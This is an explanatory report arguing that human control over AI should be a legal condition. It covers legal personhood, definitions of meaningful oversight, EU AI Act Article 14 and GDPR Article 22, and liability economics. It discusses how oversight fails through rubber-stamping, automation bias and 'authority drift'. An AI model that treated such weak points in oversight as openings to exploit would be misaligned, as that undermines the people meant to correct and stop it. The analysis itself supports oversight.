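# Human control as a condition of AI's legal acceptability, and the case against leaving it to states and corporations

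## The claim and the legal terms it uses

The human-control condition is the claim that an AI system may lawfully operate only while people control it. Control here means that identifiable people have the power to direct, correct and stop the system, and know enough about it to use that power. Some legal scholars add that neither governments nor companies should be free to decide how much control is enough, because both gain from loosening it. A bank saves wages when it stops paying staff to review its lending software, and a ministry can decide more benefit cases by automating the decisions. Under the full claim, either would break the law by running a system that nobody could correct or stop, however well the system performed. The full claim combines the work of several authors, who do not form a school and would not all accept each other's part of it.

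Much of its vocabulary comes from an older debate, about whether a machine could have a legal status of its own.

### Legal persons and legal objects

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. In *Should AIs be people too?*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, Brakel (2026) explains this by asking whether an AI should be allowed to own property, enter into contracts and sue people. A legal object, or thing, can do none of this. People own and sell it, and they are responsible for the damage it does. A delivery van and the software that steers it are both legal objects.

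A legal person need not be human. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, describes two central kinds of legal person in Western law: natural persons, who are human beings once born, and artificial persons, such as limited companies and states. Kurki also distinguishes passive from active personhood. An infant has passive personhood, so she can own a house and be a party to a contract, but someone else has to sign for her, and no court will hold her responsible for what she does. An adult of sound mind normally has active personhood as well, which means she can make her own contracts and is responsible for them.

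Lawyers disagree about what makes something a legal person. On what Kurki calls the orthodox view, a legal person is anything that holds a right or a duty or, in another version, has the capacity to hold one. Everything else is a thing. Kurki objects that this view doesn't fit how the law has treated slaves and animals. Slaves in the United States before the Civil War were property for most purposes but could be held criminally liable. Animals are things in most legal systems, although welfare statutes give them protections that look much like rights. Kurki's own "bundle theory" treats personhood as a cluster of separate entitlements and burdens, so something can have several of them and lack the rest. The entitlements and burdens include protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own property, immunity from being owned, access to the courts, the power to make contracts without a representative,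 and responsibility for crimes and civil wrongs.

In this report, "AI entity" means an AI system considered as something that acts in the world and might hold its own legal status. If Kurki is right, the question of whether an AI entity should be a legal person is several smaller questions. For example, a legislature could let an AI entity hold money to compensate its victims and still let its owner sell it or switch it off.

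Companies are the usual precedent for treating robots as legal persons. In *Robot as a Legal Entity, Legal Dream or Nightmare?* (2017), Robert van den Hoven van Genderen, a law scholar at VU University Amsterdam, traces artificial persons from the corporate bodies of Rome to the Dutch East India Company of 1602. A company can own property, sue and be sued in its own name. But it can't decide or sign anything itself, so people must act for it. Its directors decide, and the law counts their decision as the company's. Horst Eidenmüller, in a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2017), rejects the company as a model for robots because, he writes, corporations always act "through" humans, and humans still take the final decisions, "at least for the time being".

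The corporate precedent shows that a legislature can grant rights and duties to something that is not human. It does not settle whether a legislature should do so when no human acts on that thing's behalf, a question now under discussion. Brakel reports that in June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a plan in the *Financial Times* for "non-human corporations". From here on, "a company run by AI" means a legally registered company in which software makes the decisions, with no human manager or owner directing it.

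Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, sorts the reasons a state might grant personhood into two groups. Instrumental reasons are practical, since personhood can make it easier to hold someone to account or to administer property and contracts. Inherent reasons concern the candidate's moral worth or autonomy. Chesterman finds that neither kind yet justifies personhood for AI.

### Legality, legitimacy and discretion

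Legality is conformity with the law in force. Legitimacy is the rightfulness of power, which legal permission alone does not establish. Until a reform of the mid-1950s, a married woman in the Netherlands needed her husband's permission to perform legal acts. The husband's power was legal, but hardly anyone today would call it legitimate. The same distinction applies to AI. If a statute authorised a tax office to let software impose fines, a taxpayer could accept that a fine was lawful and still question whether software can rightfully punish people.

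Discretion is freedom to choose within the law, without having to meet a standard that others can enforce. Someone under a legal duty can still have discretion. If a statute requires a hospital to supervise its diagnostic software "as it considers appropriate", the hospital sets its own standard. A patient who thinks that one nurse cannot watch four hundred screens has no grounds to sue, because the hospital has done what it considered appropriate. If the statute instead requires a doctor to examine each diagnosis, with the authority to reject it, an inspector can check whether the hospital complies, and a judge can enforce the requirement.

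Those who want the law to make human control a condition for AI are asking for a change in legality. They want to take discretion away from companies and governments, and their reasons are legitimacy and accountability. Accountability means being identifiable, obliged to explain, and open to sanction for what was done.

### How the question arose

In 1972 the legal scholar Christopher Stone asked whether trees should be able to bring lawsuits, and wondered in a footnote whether similar reasoning might apply to computers. Solum (1992) examined the question about computers in a full article, *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, but called it "only theoretical" because no program of the time had capacities that would justify a serious judicial inquiry.

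Solum was interested partly in the philosophy of mind, where philosophers were disputing whether a computer could ever truly think. He proposed to turn their dispute into cases that a court might have to decide. In one, someone tries to appoint an AI as a trustee, a person who manages property for the benefit of others. In the other, an AI claims the individual rights in the United States Constitution. Solum argued that putting the matter to a judge forces people to say what practical difference their arguments make. If a philosopher insists that a program only shuffles symbols and understands nothing, the court will ask whether that should stop the program from managing a trust. Solum also regarded the law as a store of practical judgments against which people could check their intuitions about machines. His questions were about what an AI would have to be capable of, and a system could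 pass every test of competence without settling the separate question of whether people must keep control of it.

By 2017 the worry had become a more practical one about who pays when a robot injures someone. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is a non-binding resolution with recommendations to the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's legislation. Its most famous suggestion was that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually be given the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. Parliament's legal affairs committee had proposed the idea in a draft of May 2016.

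Parliament reasoned that a robot cannot itself be liable under existing law. A victim can recover from a manufacturer, operator, owner or user by tracing the robot's act to that person and showing that he or she could have foreseen and avoided it. The more autonomous the robot, the harder this becomes, until the victim may be unable to identify anyone who must pay. Parliament knew of strict liability, which makes a person pay without proof of fault, but doubted that it would be enough for machines that learn from their own experience and behave unpredictably. An electronic person would give the victim someone to claim against.

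In the same resolution, Parliament called it essential to guarantee that "humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". This fits poorly with its own definition of a robot's autonomy as the ability to make and carry out decisions "independently of external control or influence". The two can be reconciled if control comes in degrees, so that a machine might choose its own route while a person keeps the power to stop it. Parliament did not say how much control it meant. It also did not link control to the interests of those who would have to exercise it, although it warned elsewhere that robotics could concentrate wealth and influence in the hands of a minority.

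According to RENFORCE Blog (2018), a legal blog at Utrecht University, experts soon responded to the proposal with an open letter asking the Commission not to create such a status. They also disputed the assumption that no human could be held liable for what a self-learning robot does.

Van den Hoven van Genderen discusses "AI entities" and compares them with the persons the law already recognizes in two book chapters, *Do We Need New Legal Personhood in the Age of Robots and AI?* (2018) and *Does Future Society Need Legal Personhood for Robots and AI?* (2019). In the later chapter he asks whether a natural person must always be in the loop, meaning that a human being has to act before a decision takes effect. He suggests, with some irony, that people hesitate to give AI legal personhood because they fear a "robot uprising", believe in their own superiority and always want to stay in charge.

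In other writings from those years, van den Hoven van Genderen is open to loosening human control under certain conditions. The 2017 article makes legal status for robots depend on social need, which it says arises once a robot's autonomous intelligence, multiplied by society's demand for it, exceeds human intelligence. None of these quantities has a unit, so the formula is shorthand for a judgment. Until that need arises, whoever decided to put a system into service should bear the legal effects of what it does. If a robot with some legal status of its own went wrong, a guardian could take charge of it, much as a guardian does for an adult who has lost the capacity to decide. Robohub's *Artificial people* (2017), an article for general readers, goes further and proposes that the law accept a suitably certified robot as "an equal partner in performing legal acts". In *Robo Sapiens and Data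 Protection* (2018), he is less confident that humans remain in control, writing that they can still take over from their machines, or "at least we think we still have that option".

The second half of the claim, the warning against leaving the matter to states and corporations, comes from other writers. In the abstracts of both chapters, he compares robots with states and corporations as existing legal persons, and he gives no warning about their motives. In the 2017 article, he expects government and parliament to decide whether to change the law.

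### The argument in five steps

Put together, the case for the full claim runs like this:

1. Someone the law can reach must answer for what an AI system does.
2. Power over people is rightful only if people exercise it and answer for it.
3. Human control secures both.
4. Companies and governments have interests in weakening that control.
5. Therefore human control must be a legal condition that binds them, and not their choice.

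Steps 1 and 2 are claims about how things ought to be, and no experiment could refute them. They also have different requirements. An insurance fund that pays every victim of a faulty benefits program would partly meet the demand for accountability in step 1, but it would leave the program in charge of who gets benefits, which is contrary to step 2. Steps 3 and 4 are largely claims of fact. Researchers can test whether people who supervise a system catch its errors, and anyone can look at what firms and states have done when control cost them money or slowed them down.

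As worded, step 3 means only that human control is sufficient to secure accountability and rightful power. A law that forbids every AI system outside human control needs the stronger claim that nothing else would secure them. Someone who believes that strict liability, compulsory insurance or a new kind of legal person could do so can accept that human control works and still see no reason to make it a condition of legality.

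A reader may also accept steps 1 to 3 but not the claim about interests. A company whose software injures customers faces lawsuits and lost business, which could seem reason enough for it to keep its systems under control. On that view, people must control AI, but the company can be left to work out how, since it knows its own systems best.

Others may agree that companies and governments want weaker human control but draw a different conclusion. If human supervisors make more mistakes than the systems they supervise, removing them could also be in the public's interest. Someone who deeply distrusts companies and governments might instead find a condition on how they use AI too mild, and want certain uses banned outright. Step 5 also has a difficulty, because governments make the law. They would have to enact any legal condition meant to bind them, and could later repeal it.

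## What counts as human control

Step 3 of the argument is that human control secures both accountability and rightful power. Whether it does depends on what people must be able to do to count as controlling a system. Lawyers, engineers and officials use "control" for at least five arrangements, and a person can have one without the others.

An invented example helps to distinguish them. A city benefits office buys software that decides applications for housing support. A caseworker has to confirm each decision before the office sends it, and she gets 300 in a working day of seven and a half hours, which leaves ninety seconds for each. Her screen shows the applicant's name, the decision and a score. She can click "confirm" or "query", but a queried case comes back the next morning with the same result, and her manager counts queries against her daily target.

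Now suppose the office splits the 300 decisions among ten caseworkers, so each decision gets fifteen minutes. The caseworkers can open the applicant's file and overrule the software, and the office sends out what they decide.

### Five arrangements that people call control

The caseworker is a human in the loop because she approves each decision. If a colleague instead watched the software send letters on its own and stepped in when one looked wrong, he would be exercising human oversight. Most decisions would go out without his involvement.

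The office's IT manager can stop the software, but he may not know whether its decisions are right, so his power is of little use unless someone tells him when to use it. The city council sets the software's aims when it decides who should qualify for support and how many wrongful payments it will tolerate. That gives the council power over thousands of cases, though it may never hear of a mistake in any one of them.

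A company may own the software, and the city may have to compensate a family that the software wrongly turned down, without doing any of these things. Ownership normally brings a legal right to give instructions, but that right is of little use if nobody can make the system follow them, and liability determines who pays after the software has made a mistake.

Several people may hold between them the powers that the human-control condition requires, but no single arrangement on its own guarantees them all.

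### Tracking and tracing

Much of the theory of human control began with the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2013 the British non-governmental organisation Article 36 began arguing that international law should require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, according to *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024). One worry was that a soldier might press a fire button because a computer told him to, without really understanding what he was doing. Many states preferred the idea of meaningful human control to an outright ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it did not require them to define autonomy. They did not settle what the phrase meant, and *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* still describes the concept as vague and contested in law.

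In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define human control precisely. They started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia may see every reason to go out and help someone in the street, but still be unable to go. His behaviour does not respond to the reason, so he lacks the kind of control that responsibility requires.

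The tracking condition applies this idea to machines. A system tracks human reasons if it would behave differently when the relevant moral reasons or facts were different. Good results are not enough to meet this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

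The benefits software might have a similar defect. Suppose it turns down anyone who cannot produce last month's payslip, although the city's rules make an exception for people fleeing violence at home. One applicant has left her violent husband, who kept her papers. The software would turn her down whether or not she was fleeing violence, so it does not track that reason. The condition applies to the whole process, including the people in it, so a caseworker could make up for the defect. She could not do so in ninety seconds with no file to read, but she could with fifteen minutes and the power to overrule the software, at least when the file mentions the violence.

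The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon.

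A benefits office can easily get into the same position. The engineers who built the software know how often it errs, but assume that the caseworker catches the errors. The caseworker does not know the error rate, though she knows that applicants will blame her. More time alone would not solve this. Someone would also have to tell her what the software tends to get wrong, or the head of the office would have to find out and accept responsibility for it.

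Neither condition requires anyone to be present when the system acts, and neither mentions a power to stop it. Designers or legislators may supply the reasons that a system tracks. Control in this sense also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and still uses it for an unlawful attack meets both conditions and is culpable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present their conditions as necessary but not as a complete definition, so a legislature could also require a power to stop the system without contradicting them.

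### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the individual supervisor. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and hold that a person can reduce risk effectively only if she meets four requirements.

The caseworker needs causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. "Pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, do not count. Her query button is a pseudo-option because the result always comes back unchanged. If she could halt every payment in the city by pulling a plug, she would have causal power, even though the option is unattractive and she would hardly use it over one doubtful case.

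She also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, including what might go wrong and what she could do about it. A name and a score are not enough for this. She needs self-control, which means being able to decide on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can deprive her of it, and so can a job too dull for any normal person to concentrate on. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. A caseworker who mainly wants to meet her daily target has a reason to confirm everything.

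On this account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for how she does the job. The account also implies that the caseworker with ninety seconds is not morally responsible for the wrong decisions she confirms, which is awkward for the benefits office. People in her position may sense that they are not responsible. In the experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash than participants who had one.

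The ten caseworkers who can overrule the software have causal power and much better epistemic access. Whether they stay attentive and well motivated depends on how the office organizes their work. If it requires a written report when they overrule the software but not when they confirm its decision, some will confirm decisions they believe are wrong, a danger Sterz and colleagues point out. The method of checking also matters. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people twenty minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

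Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They say an overseer has to be effective enough for the context, but they leave open how much is enough. A law could name all four requirements and still let the benefits office decide how effective an overseer must be.

### Gates and switches

The original software waits for the caseworker's click before it sends out a decision. If it instead sent each decision out after ninety seconds unless she objected, and the office honoured her objections, her day would feel much the same.

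In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that such a change gives the human a different kind of role. While the software waits for the caseworker, her role is constitutive, because there is no decision without it. Once the software proceeds by default, her role is corrective, because she can prevent or change a decision that would otherwise go out without her. They compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch. A well-known scale of automation published in 2000 puts the two arrangements on neighbouring levels, treating the change as a small increase in the machine's authority.

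Correction can happen at different times. A supervisor may step in before a decision takes effect, or read the logs at the end of the week and have the software adjusted, which helps next week's applicants. She may also set limits in advance, for instance that the software must never turn down a family with a newborn child. Baum and Laux count such limits as corrective only if people can revise them after seeing how the system behaves. Likewise, setting a system's aims is a form of control only if people can revise those aims later. A council that fixes the rules once and cannot reopen them has helped to design the system but has no continuing control over it.

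A gate may give humans very little control. The caseworker who confirms 300 decisions a day is necessary to each one, but Baum and Laux would not call her a human overseer. They reserve that term for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and in a position to intervene to substantially reduce its risks. The ten caseworkers come closer, but they also help produce the decisions they are supposed to check, so they may lack the distance that checking requires.

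One remedy is to add independent reviewers at another level. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish people who correct single outputs as they appear from developers who examine the system's behaviour in aggregate and from compliance officers who enforce the rules. In the benefits office, a caseworker who sees thirty files a day would probably miss that the software turns down applicants from one district far more often than others, but someone who saw a month's decisions together might notice.

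### Authority inside an institution

An office could meet all these requirements on the day it installs the software and fail them two years later. Arthur Sidney, an attorney who advises on AI governance, addresses this problem by treating meaningful human control as a property of institutions (paper abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?*, 2026). In his account, a responsible person or body must receive the relevant information, have authority over the particular function and have the practical means to intervene. It must also keep that capacity as systems and suppliers change.

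Sidney's Institutional Authority Test, proposed in October 2026, has six parts: authority, intervention authority, accountability, runtime governance, coordination and public legitimacy. If these terms have their ordinary meanings, the caseworker with ninety seconds fails the first part, because she has a formal role in deciding claims but cannot change the result. The ten caseworkers can decide individual claims but may lack the authority to suspend the software after it has made the same mistake fifty times. Someone above them therefore needs that authority, and someone has to answer to applicants for how the office uses it.

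The remaining parts of the test concern more than the caseworkers' own work. Runtime governance means that supervision continues while the software is in use, so that someone examines each update from the supplier. Coordination requires the supplier, the IT department and the caseworkers to tell each other what they find. Public legitimacy depends on whether the city's residents have good reason to accept the arrangement at all, and giving caseworkers more time cannot settle that.

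Sidney uses the term "authority drift" for the gradual transfer of practical decision power to AI systems or outside suppliers without anyone explicitly deciding to give it up. The benefits office might begin with ten caseworkers who read every file. Because the software seems reliable, the office leaves posts vacant as people retire, until one caseworker is left clicking through 300 decisions.

An institution can divide authority among several people and still meet the test if one can trace the path from evidence to decision to enforceable action. In an opinion piece for the news site FedScoop, Sidney urges government agencies to set this up before deploying a system, using audit trails, procurement standards and designated officials who can override or suspend the system.

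### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

None of these tests is law. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making them legal duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III (Future of Life Institute online edition), includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, so the housing software would be high-risk. The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it and in this case is the city.

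The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the article on human oversight as it stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires systems to be designed so that natural persons can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

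Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
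- (e) intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Sterz and colleagues match points (a) and (c) with epistemic access, and points (d) and (e) with causal power and self-control. They find little in the article that corresponds to fitting intentions, since the law regulates what people do more than what they want. They also note that point (c) covers the system's output, but no point covers its input. A caseworker might understand what a score means without knowing that the software calculated it from last year's income.

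The caseworker's job as first described falls short of this list. Point (d) requires that she be able to override the software, which she cannot do, and she can learn little about its limitations from a bare score. The ten caseworkers who can read files and overrule the software meet point (d), but they would still need training on its weaknesses, and they or a colleague would need a way to halt it.

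Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Paragraph 5 therefore requires what Baum and Laux call a gate, while a working switch can be enough to satisfy the rest of the article.

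The city has duties of its own under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that even proper use may create certain risks. But Article 26 leaves the city free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, and it sets no maximum caseload. An inspector who thought ninety seconds was too little would have to argue from words like "necessary" and "effectively". Technical standards will help define these words. According to Sterz and colleagues, however, following a standard creates only a presumption of compliance, and in a dispute the courts must decide what effective oversight means.

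Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica (2026) make a more radical criticism in *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight*, where they call oversight under Article 14 an "institutionalized fiction". They argue that an overseer sees only an interface made for human eyes, never the system's real operations, which consist of numerical values that only machines can read. This is a serious difficulty for anyone trying to find out why a system errs. It matters less to a caseworker who wants to know whether a particular decision is wrong, because she can compare the decision with the applicant's file and the city's rules.

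Neither article binds the benefits office yet. Their duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Under the amended timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, such as the housing software, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

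### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018, so it already covers the office. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example where a statute authorises such decisions and provides safeguards.

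The word "solely" seems to let a lender avoid the article by having software score every applicant and an employee sign the refusals. The EU Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in *SCHUFA* (Case C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders, who then grant or refuse the loans. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

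An applicant for housing support could try the same argument. If the supplier's software sends the office a result and the caseworker confirms it in ninety seconds, with no means of changing it, the software has effectively made the decision. *SCHUFA* concerned private credit, so a court would still have to extend that ruling's reasoning to a benefits office. The argument would be much weaker against the ten caseworkers, who read the file and can reach a different result.

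Article 22 protects an individual against a particular kind of decision, so a court applying it has to ask whether a person took part in deciding that individual's case. Article 14 regulates the design of a system, and a court applying it will have to ask whether people could effectively oversee that system. According to Baum and Laux, the wording of Article 22 seems to require a person to approve a decision before it takes effect, while Article 14 requires a means of intervening that somebody is able and prepared to use.

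The two questions can have different answers. Read literally, Article 22 might permit the caseworker's ninety-second confirmations because a human took part, but they would not count as effective oversight under Article 14. Conversely, software that decides every claim on its own could satisfy Article 14 if trained staff monitor it and can reverse anything it does, but each unreviewed decision would still be solely automated and would need one of the exceptions in Article 22. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-run switch may protect people better than the gate Article 22 appears to require. *SCHUFA* narrows the gap somewhat, because the Court considered how heavily the lender relied on the score as well as who took the final step.

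### An owner who is liable but cannot stop the system

In a hypothetical case, a woman owns twenty delivery robots. The manufacturer runs their software on its own servers, and only its engineers can send the command that halts them. The law makes her pay for any injury the robots cause, whether or not she was at fault. If a robot starts driving on the pavement at full speed, she can only telephone the manufacturer.

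Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, she lacks causal power, so she is not an effective overseer and is not morally responsible for what the robot does that evening, even though the law will hold her liable. She is neither a gate nor a switch in Baum and Laux's terms. She would also fail the part of Sidney's test about authority to intervene. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control.

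The answer is less simple under tracing, which looks for responsibility in earlier choices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such cases to drunk driving, where a driver who could not help crashing is still responsible for having chosen to drink. If the owner knew when she bought the robots that she would be unable to stop them, and understood what they might do, the accident may trace back to her purchase, and she could deserve blame for putting them on the street even though she cannot control them there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also point out that strict liability requires only a causal connection to the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity. A strict liability rule that makes her pay is therefore no evidence that she could have prevented the injury.

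The robots may still be under human control. If the manufacturer's engineers watch them, can redirect and halt them, and know when to do so, identifiable people have the powers the human-control condition requires. The owner pays for the harm even though the engineers have control, and a legislature might want to bring liability and control closer together. But if the engineers cannot stop the robots either, the condition forbids anyone to run them, even if the owner is insured and has compensated every victim in full.

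## The accountability argument: someone must answer for what an AI system does

The owner of the twenty delivery robots has to pay for an injury she could not have prevented. That may be hard on her, but it gives the injured pedestrian someone to sue. The first step of the argument for human control is that a party the law can reach must answer for whatever an AI system does, so that victims always have someone to sue.

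A court can hold a party accountable by ordering it to pay, requiring it to explain itself or punishing it. According to the accountability argument, none of this works on an AI system itself, so a human, or an organization that humans run, must answer for what the system does.

For now, victims sue the company that made the system. *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (Kaste, 2026) reports that families of people killed or injured in a mass shooting in Canada sued OpenAI over the shooter's exchanges with ChatGPT. But some legal scholars think it may soon be necessary to take legal action against the AI as well, which raises the question of what a victim would gain.

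### Why an AI system cannot answer for itself

An AI system owns nothing under present law, so a judgment against it would be worth nothing to the victim. A legislature could let it hold money and require its makers to put some in its account. But the account could be emptied, and the victim would then have no other way to make the system answer for the harm, whereas a bankrupt person can still apologise or go to prison.

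It can also be hard to explain why an AI system did something. In 2024 New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot that advised people on running a business. It told some of them that they could legally take some of their workers' tips, as Farrar (2026) recounts in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* Nobody at City Hall had written that answer, and perhaps nobody could say exactly why the model produced it. But a judge could still ask officials why they had put the chatbot online and how they had tested it. The chatbot could generate answers to the same questions, but it would face no penalty if they were false.

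A fine deters people because they would rather keep the money, but it can influence software only if the software acts to protect the money. A government can order a company to delete or retrain a dangerous system, but it can do much the same with any dangerous product, such as recalling a faulty car, without finding the product guilty.

Some of these obstacles are legal and could be removed. Chesterman argues that most legal systems could grant AI systems legal personhood today, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. If he is right, AI systems can't pay because legislators have chosen not to make them legal persons, and the accountability argument needs a reason why legislators should keep to that choice.

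### Legal persons with empty pockets

The best-known argument against making AI systems legal persons is that people would use the new legal person to avoid responsibility. Three scholars made this argument in 2017 in response to the European Parliament's suggestion of "electronic persons". They regarded legal personhood as a useful fiction that a legislature can grant if it serves the people the law already protects. They then asked what would happen when a robot with legal rights violated someone else's rights.

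They feared that a business could give its riskiest work to an electronic person with little money, so that victims would have to sue the robot while the business kept the profits. With a company, a judge can disregard the company and hold the people behind it liable, which lawyers call piercing the veil. Judges seldom do this, and it would be useless against a robot that nobody directs, because there would be no one behind it to hold liable.

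Their main example is the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to corner the world market in tin. The Council was a legal person and ran up debts in its own name. When the price of tin collapsed, the Council could not pay, and its creditors tried to recover the money from the member states. The creditors' contracts were with the Council, and the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, found no rule that made the states liable.

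Chesterman applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. If the car were a legal person, its manufacturer could say that the car should pay the damages, although the car owns nothing. He also thinks commerce can do without AI personhood, because software already makes contracts on people's behalf and the law treats its mistakes as theirs, as it would a slip of the pen. He would rather make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight, and require financial security for possible harm. Only the duties of oversight concern human control, while the other measures help victims find a responsible party and get paid.

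Chesterman finds no evidence so far that any AI system experiences anything, and warns that people readily attribute feelings to machines with names and faces. He would leave open the question of whether an AI system might deserve personhood, in case such evidence appears. Even then, a system that deserved protection from cruelty might be unable to compensate someone it injured, so the accountability argument would be largely unaffected.

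Kalantry's *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (2025) extends the objection to AI systems that do have money. Developers might fund them inadequately, and a victim would usually do better to sue the developer, which is bound to have more money than it has set aside for its product. This is a good reason not to let an AI system replace its developer as defendant, but a weaker reason against a law that made both liable, since the victim could then claim from either.

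### What makes a company answer

The comparison with companies helps supporters of AI personhood only if a company could answer for harm without people in control of it. American courts have rarely had to say whether one could. In a study published in 2021, a legal scholar searched US case law from 1809 onwards for decisions on whether an artificial entity was a legal person and found 53 cases: ten from the Supreme Court, 22 from lower federal courts and 21 from state courts. The scholar sorted the grounds that judges gave into 32 conditions and counted how often each appeared. Judges considered whether a statute made the entity a person in 47% of the cases, whether it could sue and be sued in 40%, and whether a statute that did not name the entity covered it by implication in 15%. Autonomy, which academic writing on AI personhood often treats as central, came up in only one case (2%).

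The scholar noticed that some of this reasoning is circular, because an entity can normally sue only if the law already treats it as a person. Some judges, including those in a quarter of the lower state court cases, also asked whether the entity was made up of individuals, which is true of a company but not of an AI system. The scholar concluded that existing case law prevents courts from making AI systems legal persons and should make legislators hesitate. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, also expect courts to wait for legislation.

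The count covers what judges wrote about companies, public bodies and similar entities. It cannot measure how much each condition mattered to the result. Being "made up of individuals" also differs from being "under the control of individuals". Shareholders make up part of a large company, for example, but most have no say in its daily decisions.

Whether victims are compensated can depend more on a company's assets than on who controls it. Suppose a company has $20 million in the bank, and all its directors die in a plane crash the day after one of its lorries hits a cyclist. The cyclist can still sue, and a court can still take the money from the company's account. Now suppose a second company has $300 and a conscientious director who supervises everything it does. Unless she is personally at fault, its victims will get $300. The Tin Council was more like the second company, because its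 member states controlled it but their control didn't help its creditors.

A victim needs both a defendant with assets and a court that can seize them. The United Nations has far more money than the Tin Council had, but there is still no reliable procedure for suing an international organisation.

People matter more for explanation and punishment. With its directors dead, the first company would need someone to search its records and answer the cyclist's lawyers. The threat of dissolution deters a company because its managers would lose their jobs and its shareholders their investment. Dissolving a company in which no human had a stake would prevent it from doing further harm, but no one would have feared the penalty beforehand.

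### Ten million dollars of harm

Suppose a company run by AI holds $50,000, and its software injures a hundred people, who lose $100,000 each. The harm comes to $10 million, but if the victims can claim only from the company, they get $500 each.

Suppose also that the chance of such an accident is 5% a year, and that a safety measure costing $200,000 a year would reduce it to 1%. The measure would prevent an average of $400,000 of harm a year (4% of $10 million), so it is worth its price. But whether anyone has a financial reason to buy it depends on who would have to pay for the accident.

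| Who pays for the accident | What victims recover | What the measure saves the payer per year | Worth buying for the payer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | $50,000 (0.5%) | $2,000 | No |
| The company and a liable owner with $4 million | $4.05 million (40.5%) | $162,000 | No |
| The company and a liable owner with $20 million | $10 million (100%) | $400,000 | Yes |
| An insurer that adjusts the premium to the risk | $10 million (100%) | $400,000, through a lower premium | Yes |
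| An insurer that charges a fixed premium | $10 million (100%) | Nothing | No |

Making the owner liable helps the victims in every case, but it gives him sufficient reason to prevent the accident only if he has enough to lose. An owner with $4 million can lose only that much, so he ignores any harm beyond it.

Compulsory insurance can compensate everyone in full without deterring anyone, because a company that pays a fixed premium gains nothing by being careful. If the insurer adjusts the premium to the risk, buying the safety measure cuts the premium from $500,000 a year to $100,000, ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit. But the insurer must know enough about the software to tell whether the measure works. It must also know how much cover to require, which is difficult because, as Kalantry notes, nobody yet knows how much harm AI can do.

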